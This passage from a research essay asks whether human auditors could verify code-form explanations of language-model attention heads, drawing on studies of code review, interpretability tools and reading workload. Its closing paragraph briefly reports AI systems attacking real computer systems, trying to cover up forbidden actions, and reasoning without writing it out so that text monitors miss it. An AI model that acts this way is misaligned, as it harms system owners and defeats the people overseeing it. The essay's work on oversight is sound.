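The unseen code comes closest to an auditor's situation, because an auditor has not written the explanations and has no memory of them. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own work, but for only 34.3% of those they found in the code produced with the model. Having written the code therefore helped partly because participants remembered it. Two of the three unseen solutions also came from a language model, which makes them a little more like the programs in the attention-head library.

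Finding 66.9% of the faults sounds respectable, but an auditor may need to find all of them. If each find is independent of the others, the chance of catching all five is

0.669 × 0.669 × 0.669 × 0.669 × 0.669 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. For code with four faults, the same calculation gives 20% for unseen code, 41% for code produced with a language model and 61% for a reader's own code.

Whether a reader finds one fault is unlikely to be fully independent of whether they find the others, so the true share of readers who find all five could be higher or lower. If some readers are much better than others, the good ones will often find every fault, which raises the share. In the extreme case, two thirds of readers would find all five and the rest would find none. But if one fault is very hard to see, nearly everyone will miss it, and the share could be close to zero even if readers still find two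 thirds of the faults on average.

A second reader would help if the two miss different faults. If they miss faults independently, the chance of finding a given fault rises from 67% with one reader to 89% with two, and the chance of finding all five rises from 13% to 56%. The second reader would help less if both had the same misleading expectations.

Participants judged their own understanding better here than in the experiments on STL. Before they knew they would be looking for faults, they rated how well they understood the code they had produced on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault found. But Oertel and colleagues did not collect these ratings for unseen code, so the ratings don't show whether auditors could judge their own understanding of somebody else's program.

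The faults were also small changes to working code, and the reader had a description of the correct behaviour. An unfaithful explanation of an attention head may contain no such fault.

### When nobody mentions a fault

Oertel and colleagues' participants had been told to look for faults. Experiments on code review, in which programmers read a proposed change to software before it takes effect, show how much difference such an instruction makes. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review about 160 lines of Java. The code contained two security flaws. It wrote users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

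| Instructions | Found the error-log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review the code, focusing on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A single instruction made a large difference. Some reviewers who had not received it said afterwards that they had been focusing on other things, such as how readable the code was. Others did not know enough about security to recognise the problem.

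Even so, about half of those told to focus on security missed the first flaw, and two in five missed the second. Braz and colleagues gave two more groups a security checklist along with the instruction. The checklist did not significantly improve results further, even when the researchers cut it to seven items, all relevant to the code.

Knowing that a flaw exists doesn't always help a reader find it, either. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check user input. Some saw a version open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form. The attack appears in textbooks and even in popular culture, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the flaw.

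The others saw a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday but did not reject negative numbers. If a day costs $100, an order for −5 days costs −$500, so the company pays the employee. Anyone could predict the cost of five days, but only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) noticed the problem. As with the robot that waits before entering R, readers find the problem only if they think of an unusual case.

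The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of these 80 people, 60 still did not find it. The warning helped some people, but most needed to know what kind of flaw to look for. Faults in programs extracted from neural networks may be especially hard to find, because no textbook lists the common kinds.

Braz and colleagues also cite a study by Edmundson and colleagues (2013) as evidence that manual security review is relatively ineffective. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found them all. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even at Oertel and colleagues' rate of 66.9% per fault, only about 6% of readers, or two in 30, would be expected to find all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more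 accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more only because they were more willing to report anything suspicious.

### Is an auditor better or worse placed?

An auditor of explanations written as code would lack some of the help that these participants had. In most of the experiments, participants had a clear standard to judge by, such as winning a game or matching a written description. For an attention head, the only description may be a machine-written docstring. The auditor also has no one to say that a particular program contains a fault. Someone with a reason to hide a fault can also write misleading code.

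In other ways, the auditor's task could be easier. A program for one attention head is often much shorter than the 137 to 160 lines that Braz and colleagues' reviewers had to read. Unlike Oertel and colleagues' participants, an auditor can run the program to see what it does. An auditor can also spend more than four minutes on it, at least when there are few programs to read. But more time may not be enough. Hurley and colleagues' participants spent twice as long when they drew plans and did not do significantly better.

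Auditors can also treat every program as if it had a fault, which helped the reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study. The drawback is false alarms. Oertel and colleagues' participants made 17 wrong markings, about one for every two readers, in unseen code that contained five real faults. In a program with no faults, every marking would be a false alarm, and someone would have to spend time ruling it out.

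Training might help, but the evidence on experience is mixed. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that years of practice with formal methods best predicted how accurately people interpreted specifications, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves better programmers found faults faster, but those with more years of professional experience were slightly slower.

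Siu and colleagues think practice in finding cases that break rules may be more useful than practice in building rules. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs already involve looking for exceptions, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. These people might do better than laypeople or experts in formal methods, but neither team has tested them.

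## Do people judge a model better when they can see how it works?

So far the reader has had to judge the program itself. An auditor may also have to decide whether to accept each of a model's answers, given an account of how the model works. In experiments with thousands of people, mostly using models far simpler than a language model, seeing how the model worked often did not help.

### A price formula in plain view

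The largest test is a set of four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. One version of the model used only two facts about each apartment. Written as code, it would be:

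```python
def predicted_price(bathrooms, square_feet):
    return 350000 * bathrooms + 1000 * square_feet - 260000
```

Some participants saw these numbers on the screen. Others saw only the prediction, which made the model a black box to them. Two more groups saw a version that used eight facts, one group with its numbers shown and the other with only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that any difference between groups would come from how the model was presented.

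In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions much better than the other groups did (d of about 0.9, calculated from the reported test statistics). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the people adjusting it.

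The last apartment was a trap. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, but the model doesn't adjust for this odd combination. A good judge would therefore estimate a price well below the model's prediction. People who could see how the model worked went less far below it than people who couldn't. Based on the published tables, the difference was about $37,000, which is small relative to the price but the opposite of what one would hope for.

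The table shows what happened with this apartment in all four experiments. The effect sizes are again calculated from the reported statistics.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Corrected the model less (d = 0.19) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Corrected the model less (d = 0.34) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated the price before meeting the model | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
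| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Corrected the model less (d = 0.37) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No significant difference (d = 0.00) |

### Why visible workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people busy with the model's numbers may fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula could work out the model's inflated prediction, and that figure was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with the black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict less and had that lower figure on the screen instead.

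The later experiments help separate the two causes. In the third, participants saw their own first estimate instead of a guess of the model's prediction, and the harm disappeared. Either cause could explain this, because participants had also looked at each apartment before the model's workings could distract them. In the fourth, nobody guessed the model's prediction, yet the harm returned, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation.

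The warning in the fourth experiment told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It removed the difference for the apartment in the table. For a second apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, about half of the difference remained, though what remained could be due to chance. These results support the overload explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured what participants were looking at, and a warning would also help people who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted a formula they could see.

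The participants were members of the public who had to price a series of apartments, whereas an auditor can study the formula and look for cases where it would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed the trap. They saw that the model put a high value on each bathroom, so they knew what kind of apartment it would get wrong, and they point out that a black box would have made this much harder. The formula therefore helped them find a weakness, even though it misled participants who had it beside them while they worked.

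### Larger models and different formats

Many people struggled with even the eight-fact version of the price model. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all its workings did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, but other experiments also suggest that seeing how a model works quickly stops helping as the model gets more complex.

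Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to run three kinds of model by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a yes or no), and a neural network with just three units in its middle layer. Participants followed a worksheet to do the arithmetic for the regression and the network. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving participants space to redo the calculation. The results cover 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

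| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Tiny neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Participants could see every weight in the network, so they had a perfectly faithful account of it. After the change, they still did no better than chance. Some of them took more than half an hour to run the network on the first input.

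The second column matters more than the first, because an auditor would leave the arithmetic to a computer but does need to predict the effect of a change. Working through the network's whole calculation once did not prepare people to make that prediction.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested what makes an explanation slow to use. Participants read sets of rules about which food or medicine suited fictional aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to reach a right answer, while each new concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds.

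Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out inside the rule. This may surprise programmers, who often move a repeated condition into its own function. The finding may not hold for long programs that use the same concept many times. Each named concept appeared only twice in these rule sets, so readers had little chance to make up the time they spent learning it.

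None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed people down instead of causing more mistakes. They also dropped anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. But people did make more mistakes when asked whether a change in the input would alter the result than when asked what the rules recommended.

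The evidence on format is less consistent. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared ways of presenting a model that makes credit decisions. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. A table lists every combination of conditions beside its outcome, so a reader can look up a case without following a chain of steps. Trees did best in Slack and colleagues' experiment, which did not include tables, and Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between formulas, English and trees. Format probably matters most when the task is to look up one case, and less when a reader has to search for the case that breaks a rule.

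### Data scientists who misread their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied professionals rather than people recruited online. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses its inputs. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, imitating a crude way of filling in missing data, which produced a spike at 38 in the chart.

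Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the other seven wrote that they were "not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The charts show scores for each input. Fewer than 6% of respondents could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant, and about half misunderstood them altogether. Still, around two thirds gave the model a high rating for readiness to deploy.

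Kaur and colleagues scrambled the labels for some participants so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to what they were shown, but they did not rate the model significantly less ready to deploy. This is a tendency to approve, like the affirmation bias in the experiments on formal rules.

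Two results are more encouraging. People who were more confident that they understood the charts were also better at reading values from them (a correlation of 0.49), a far closer match between confidence and ability than Siu and colleagues found for rules. People with more machine learning experience also tended to give lower ratings for deployment.

People also read one tool's charts more accurately and with less effort than the other's. Those charts showed the model itself, and adding up their curves gave its prediction. The other tool calculated scores after the fact for a model too complex to draw. The underlying models also differed, so the charts alone may not explain the difference. If the result holds, it favours programs that replace the network exactly, like Friedman and colleagues', over programs that describe an attention head from outside. But reading a chart correctly isn't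 enough, and many of these professionals used the charts to explain away what should have worried them.

### Programs that control an agent

Programmatic policies are the closest thing to code-form explanations that people might have tested. A policy is the rule an agent, such as a game player or a simulated car, uses to choose its next action. Researchers usually train a neural network as the policy, but some search instead for a short program, often one that imitates a trained network.

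*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls its policies, which are written as programs, human-readable by construction and argues that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) reported no known systematic evaluation of the claim that people can read such programs, probably because it would require paying people who can program. It proposed a substitute in which one language model describes the program in English, another rebuilds the program from the description, and the score is the similarity between the original and the copy. The scores fell when the researchers obfuscated the code, as a measure of interpretability should. But a description good enough to rebuild a program line by line can still leave a person unable to tell where the program would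 fail.

When researchers first involved people, they asked for opinions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed 19 AI experts four kinds of policy for the video game Pong and asked which they found most interpretable. The instructions told them they did not have to read the policies carefully. Their answers can show which policy looks readable, but not whether anyone could use it to predict the agent's next move.

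*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) again measures the programs instead of testing people, because user studies are costly. Its conclusions about which kinds of policy are easier to follow resemble those of earlier user studies, which is some reason to trust the measurements for ranking policies. It also reports that no kind of policy offers the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

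A policy from *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which leaves human studies to future work, shows why they are needed. The program decides which rule to use for ordering jobs, and one of its conditions is:

`1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0`

Here `AO` is high when many operations are available, and `ST` is high when their durations vary a lot. The signs show that a high `AO` favours the rule and a high `ST` counts against it. The condition is short, but predicting what the program will do in a given case may not be easy, because readers have to weigh five quantities at once. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study did the same kind of calculation for a logistic regression. They had a worksheet and were right 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

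*ReShap* (November 2026) described a better kind of test, in which people see a moment from an Atari game together with a readable policy and work out what the agent will do. This can show whether they can use the policy. In a second task, they watch pairs of clips and rate how much they trust the original agent and the readable one. These ratings can't show whether the trust is deserved, since people may trust both agents equally and be wrong about both.

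### Predicting what a language model will do

Experiments with language models are newer and tend to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's own explanation of its earlier answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more right answers in 700.

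The illusion of explanatory depth usually shrinks when people have to produce an explanation. These participants received explanations instead, and became much more confident while learning very little. However, the explanations were GPT-4's descriptions of itself in ordinary language, and may have had little to do with its internal workings. People could learn more from a faithful program, but it could also make them overconfident in the same way, because they could not tell from the text alone whether it was faithful.

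A test of whether explanations help needs a comparison group without them, because people can already predict a good deal about a model's behavior, and an explanation of its internals is useful only if it improves on those predictions. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. The researchers compared 80 people's predictions with measurements taken inside the model. Predicted and measured empathy were fairly closely correlated (0.68), but people consistently misjudged the strength of several traits.

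Researchers who study model internals seldom test whether their findings predict behaviour on unseen data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that they should, and gives an example. Small models learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. The string `)(` satisfies only the first. The models' attention patterns helped predict which rule a model would follow on strings like this, even when the model did not use those patterns in any straightforward way to reach its answer. So a program that only predicts attention could still help an auditor predict behaviour, though this evidence comes from specialists studying a toy task.

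*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of the field, recommends showing people explanations of a model's components, asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their predictions with those of people who saw no explanation. It adds that human studies are usually expensive. Language models are a cheaper substitute for human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation. A language model that can already predict how models tend to answer may do well even when the explanation is useless.

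### When checking is cheap

Explanations clearly did help in one kind of task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

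Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left over-reliance on AI unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people did neither and accepted the answer. They argued that an explanation should help when the task is hard and checking is easy. In their mazes, the AI could highlight the path it proposed, which went through a wall if the exit was wrong.

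The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in 10 by 10 mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. The researchers also expected a benefit at 25 by 25 but did not find one, so their theory predicts the direction of the effect but not the maze size at which it starts.

They then gave other participants the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", which helped no more than giving no explanation. In another version, they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this version, though only 15 people saw it. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

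Code resembles the list of directions more than the highlighted path. It contains everything readers need, but they have to work through the steps mentally and compare the result with something else on the page. A tool could do this for them by running the program on a sentence and marking where its attention pattern differs from the head's real one.

Mistakes in the maze experiment were also easier to spot than an auditor can expect, because the researchers designed the AI's explanation to show the mistake whenever the AI was wrong. An unfaithful program may not contain anything as visible as a path through a wall. An explanation also helps only if it tells people something they couldn't work out for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment on judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and found that most of the explanations added almost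 nothing to what participants could already do.

Seeing the workings improved judgement when the model was simple and people had to predict its output, or when the display let people spot a mistake much faster than they could work it out alone. It did no measurable harm when people had formed their own view first, and little or none when a warning told them which case was unusual. A program for a single attention head may well be simple enough to meet the first condition. Warning people is harder, because someone has to know which texts are unusual for that head. Comparing the program with the head on many texts would find some of them, and an auditor who saw those texts before reading the code would be less likely to accept the code's description of the head without checking it.

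## What changes when there are thousands of programs to read?

An auditor can easily compare one program with its attention head before reading it, but Hayes and colleagues have 1,664 programs. An auditor who could judge any one of them correctly might run out of time or stop paying attention. Even an auditor who understood every program might not understand the model.

### How long would the reading take?

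Suppose each program has 30 lines and an auditor reads 300 lines an hour. The library then has 49,920 lines, and reading it once takes about 166 hours.

The reading speed comes from code review. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the cases where reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they reported fewer defects per line than average. Cohen recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. His company sold the review software Cisco was using, so it had an interest in the subject. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers reported, and some of the fast reviewers may have been reading cleaner code.

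Older advice is more cautious. *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (Fagan, 1976) describes formal inspections at IBM, where small teams went through code together at about 100 statements an hour. At that pace, the library would take about three times as long to read, and several people would have to read it together.

The figure of 30 lines is a guess, because Hayes and colleagues don't report how long their programs are. The three programs in their earlier *ViewLLM* have 9, 15 and 18 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. But the output used to generate the final library suggests that its programs are longer than 30 lines. Hayes and colleagues paid for roughly 3.5 million tokens of output and got fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, an average of at least 875 tokens each. They had told the model to write only the function, so if a line of Python takes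 10 to 12 tokens, a typical program would have between 70 and 90 lines, including comments.

| Lines per program | Basis | Lines in the library | Hours at 300 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Average of the three early programs | 23,296 | 78 |
| 30 | Round assumption | 49,920 | 166 |
| 80 | Estimate from the output tokens | 133,120 | 444 |

An auditor of one model wouldn't need to read the whole library, which covers four models. Llama-3B has 672 heads, so at 30 lines per head and 300 lines an hour, reading its programs would take about 67 hours.

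The number of weeks an auditor would need for 166 hours of reading depends on their other work. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded what 78 professional developers did at their computers over 3,148 working hours and classified about 58% of the time as comprehension. If an auditor spent that share of a 40-hour week reading the library, one reading would take about seven weeks. Reviewing code is a much smaller part of most jobs. Developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on it, according to *Modern Code Review* by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), and at that rate one reading would take about a year.

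A company could pay five people to read the library in a couple of months, which would be cheap for an important model. But these models are small, and the estimate covers only one reading of the attention programs. It doesn't include time to run them or to study the parts of the network that the library leaves out.

### Rare faults in a long series

Google's reviewers also read code in small pieces. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change had 24 lines, about the size of a short attention program. Each change came with a description, and the reviewer could ask its author questions. Google keeps each review small so that people can do it well, and divides the reviews among thousands of developers. An auditor reading a library of programs also gets small pieces, but has to read all of them.

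Most of the programs would presumably be sound, which makes the unsound ones harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The effect may be weaker for code, because reading it is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, but auditors who have approved 200 programs in a row will probably expect to approve the next one.

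An experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people looked for planted faults in short Java programs, gives a rough idea of how well an auditor would do. If one program in twenty had a single fault, the library would contain 83 faults. At the experiment's 66.9% success rate for unseen code, an auditor would find 56 of them and miss 27. Participants also made about one wrong marking for every two programs. At that rate, the auditor would raise about 800 false alarms, or 14 for every real fault found.

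The participants knew their code contained faults, so they probably marked suspected faults more freely than an auditor would after a long run of good programs. A more reluctant auditor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. Either way, someone would need a quick way to check each suspicion, because checking 800 of them at ten minutes each would take another 133 hours.

### Programs that depend on one another

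Take the text "the cat saw the". Many language models have a head that, at the second "the", looks at "cat", the word that came after "the" last time. This helps the model to continue a text that repeats itself. As a code-form explanation, the head might look like this:

```python
def attend_after_repeat(words):
    source = {}
    for i in range(len(words)):
        source[i] = 0
        for earlier in range(i):
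            if words[earlier] == words[i]:
                source[i] = earlier + 1
    return source
```

The code finds the earlier "the" and moves one place to the right. The network works differently, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous word into the current position, so the position of "cat" also records that "the" came just before it. The later head, at the second "the", searches for a position with that record.

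The "previous word" program describes the earlier head, and the function above describes the later one. Each program could match its head perfectly, but neither refers to the other because each takes only the sentence as input. If an engineer deleted the earlier head, the second program would still predict "cat", but the later head could no longer find that word unless some other head did the earlier one's job. An auditor could therefore understand both programs correctly and still be wrong about the effect of the deletion.

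Checking for such links by hand soon becomes hopeless. The 672 heads in Llama-3B form

672 × 671 / 2 = 225,456

pairs. Heads in the same layer work side by side and can't feed into one another. With 24 heads in each of the 28 layers, that rules out 7,728 pairs and leaves 217,728. At one minute each, they would take more than 3,600 hours. Chains of three heads in three different layers number about 45 million.

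Real behaviours can depend on chains of components. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes how a small model predicts the next argument name in a docstring that lists a function's inputs. This behaviour takes three levels of attention heads, each building on the one before. One of the heads does different things in different parts of the text, so no single label would fit it. The researchers believed they had found most of the core mechanism, but it recovered at most half of the model's performance, even though the model had only four attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

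Most of the 217,728 pairs surely don't matter for any one behaviour, and software can discard many of them. Huang and colleagues pruned translations of up to 16 million lines in this way, though only for small models, and the remaining programs still showed how the parts connect. A library with a separate program for each head isn't designed to show those connections.

### What newcomers to a large system rely on

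People do learn software systems far too large to read from beginning to end. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010) interviewed 18 newcomers to projects at IBM for *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*. It helped the newcomers to try things out early, learn the project's structure and customs, and get confirmation that they were on the right track.

An auditor could experiment with a program library, perhaps more easily than with most software. Every function in Hayes and colleagues' library takes one sentence and returns one attention pattern, so a person who has learned to run one can run them all. The functions also share a few helpers, which readers need to learn only once. For example, one helper splits a sentence into tokens, and another stops words from drawing on later words.

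The attention programs lack most of the structure of ordinary software. A developer who wants to know what a function is for can look up which code calls it, but the attention programs don't call one another. Although the layers put the heads in some order, a reader can't tell from a program's place in layer 12 which programs in layer 11 matter to it.

Nobody can confirm the auditor's understanding either. Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed 17 developers at Microsoft for *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*. The questions the developers most often had to put off were about design and behaviour, such as why somebody had written the code in a certain way, and often the only person who knew was a colleague who wasn't available. No such colleague exists for a neural network. Claude wrote the programs in the library, but it worked from samples of attention patterns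 and can't explain the head's behaviour beyond what those samples show. The auditor can still test the model, which for some questions is better than asking a colleague who may have forgotten.

### Fewer programs to learn

The case for libraries is stronger than the reading times suggest, because many heads do nearly the same thing. Hayes and colleagues report in their abstract that fewer than 1,000 programs can reproduce the attention of heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which have 1,520 heads in total, and that a small set of recurring programs dominates nearly all layers of Llama-3B. If a few dozen programs accounted for most of a model, an auditor could read them in an afternoon and spend the remaining time on the exceptions.

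Software can also shorten the programs themselves. Library learning finds pieces of code that recur in many programs, turns each into a function, and rewrites the programs to call it. DreamCoder, a system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), did this while solving problems, so later solutions could build on functions from earlier ones. For instance, after learning a function that returns the nth largest item of a list, it could sort a list in one line by calling that function for the largest item, the second largest and so on.

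The line is short, but readers can't follow it until they know what the learned function does, and that function relied on other learned functions. DreamCoder also gave its functions labels like `concept_15`. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *LILO*, which has a language model write a name and docstring for each new function. They found that this documentation helped the system's own language model solve more problems, but they didn't test whether it helped people. A machine-written name on a shared function can also mislead readers of every program that calls it.

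Sharing functions between programs is still likely to be worthwhile. Named concepts slowed the readers in Lage and colleagues' experiment, but a function that 300 programs call would save far more time than that. It would also be worth checking very carefully, since any fault or correction in it affects all 300.

What compression hides depends on whether it is exact. DreamCoder's rewriting leaves a program's results unchanged, so a patient reader can open every function and recover the original. Mathematical proofs can also be compressed exactly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 300 lines an hour, reading it would take about 250 hours instead of 58,000. A proof checker can confirm that the short version proves the same theorem, so nothing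 that matters is lost.

When one program describes many heads, it can miss details, because the heads are only roughly alike. Imagine a head that draws on the first word of the text 99 times in 100 and on something else, perhaps a person's name, the other time. A program that always picks the first word gets an IoU of 99/101, or 0.98. This is an excellent fit, but the program leaves out the one behaviour that an auditor might want to know about. Hayes and colleagues think their library has found the right family of program for most heads in Llama-3B but can't yet capture the particular variants. The family may be enough for an overview of the model, but finding a head that does something unusual depends on the variants.

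*ViewLLM* tried another way to reduce the number of programs, using a function that describes a head as a weighted sum of standard patterns such as "next word" and "punctuation". With ten patterns, an auditor would have ten short programs to read for the whole model. But each head would need its own ten weights, which makes 6,720 numbers for a model the size of Llama-3B, and people are poor at predicting what a weighted sum will do. The hard part would be understanding the weights, as it was in the ranking programs that Lee and colleagues audited.

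### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have recently run into a similar problem, because language models write code faster than people can review it. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes than teams that didn't, and their reviews took 91% longer. These figures suggest that reviewing had become the slow step, but they can't show that AI caused the difference, since the heavy users may have differed in other ways. Faros also sells software for measuring engineering teams.

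Reviewing code takes time even for experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Current models are much better, so developers today would probably reject fewer suggestions. They may also check less, and the researchers didn't measure how many faults the developers in the study missed.

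People can miss critical flaws even in code that anyone may read. PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, has public source code. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, which security researchers had found with the help of AI models. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) reports that the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did, although David writes that attempts to exploit them began before the patches were released.

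TWiT's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026) dates the problem to 2012, which would mean it survived in every release for 14 years. This is a weak source, an AI-written podcast summary checked by a person. The last two of those years are better documented. David, citing the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 and that the fix then stalled for months. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small team of maintainers knew of it.

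So reading did not fail completely. At least one person saw that something was wrong, but the maintainers did not understand how serious it was until AI-assisted research showed this in August 2026. Ferreira also describes PHP2Shell as a chained exploit, an attack that combines flaws, and the danger of a combination is hard to see when looking at one flaw. Something similar could happen with a program library. An auditor might notice an odd line in the program for one head and correctly judge it harmless within that head, but miss the harm it causes in combination with other parts of the model.

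The comparison is limited because PHP is far larger than the attention-head library, and people don't necessarily read public code. Nobody knows how many qualified readers had looked at the faulty lines since 2012. There may have been very few, which would suggest that publishing a library isn't enough to get it checked.

### Why two research teams changed course

The main goal of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was once to explain them completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team at Anthropic now has other priorities. For years, the team tried to break networks down into understandable components and describe how those components interact. Over the past year, it has turned to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

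The old goal had proved difficult to reach, but urgency is also much of the reason for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read a model's text can miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at working without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. They can explain a single incident without an account of every component.

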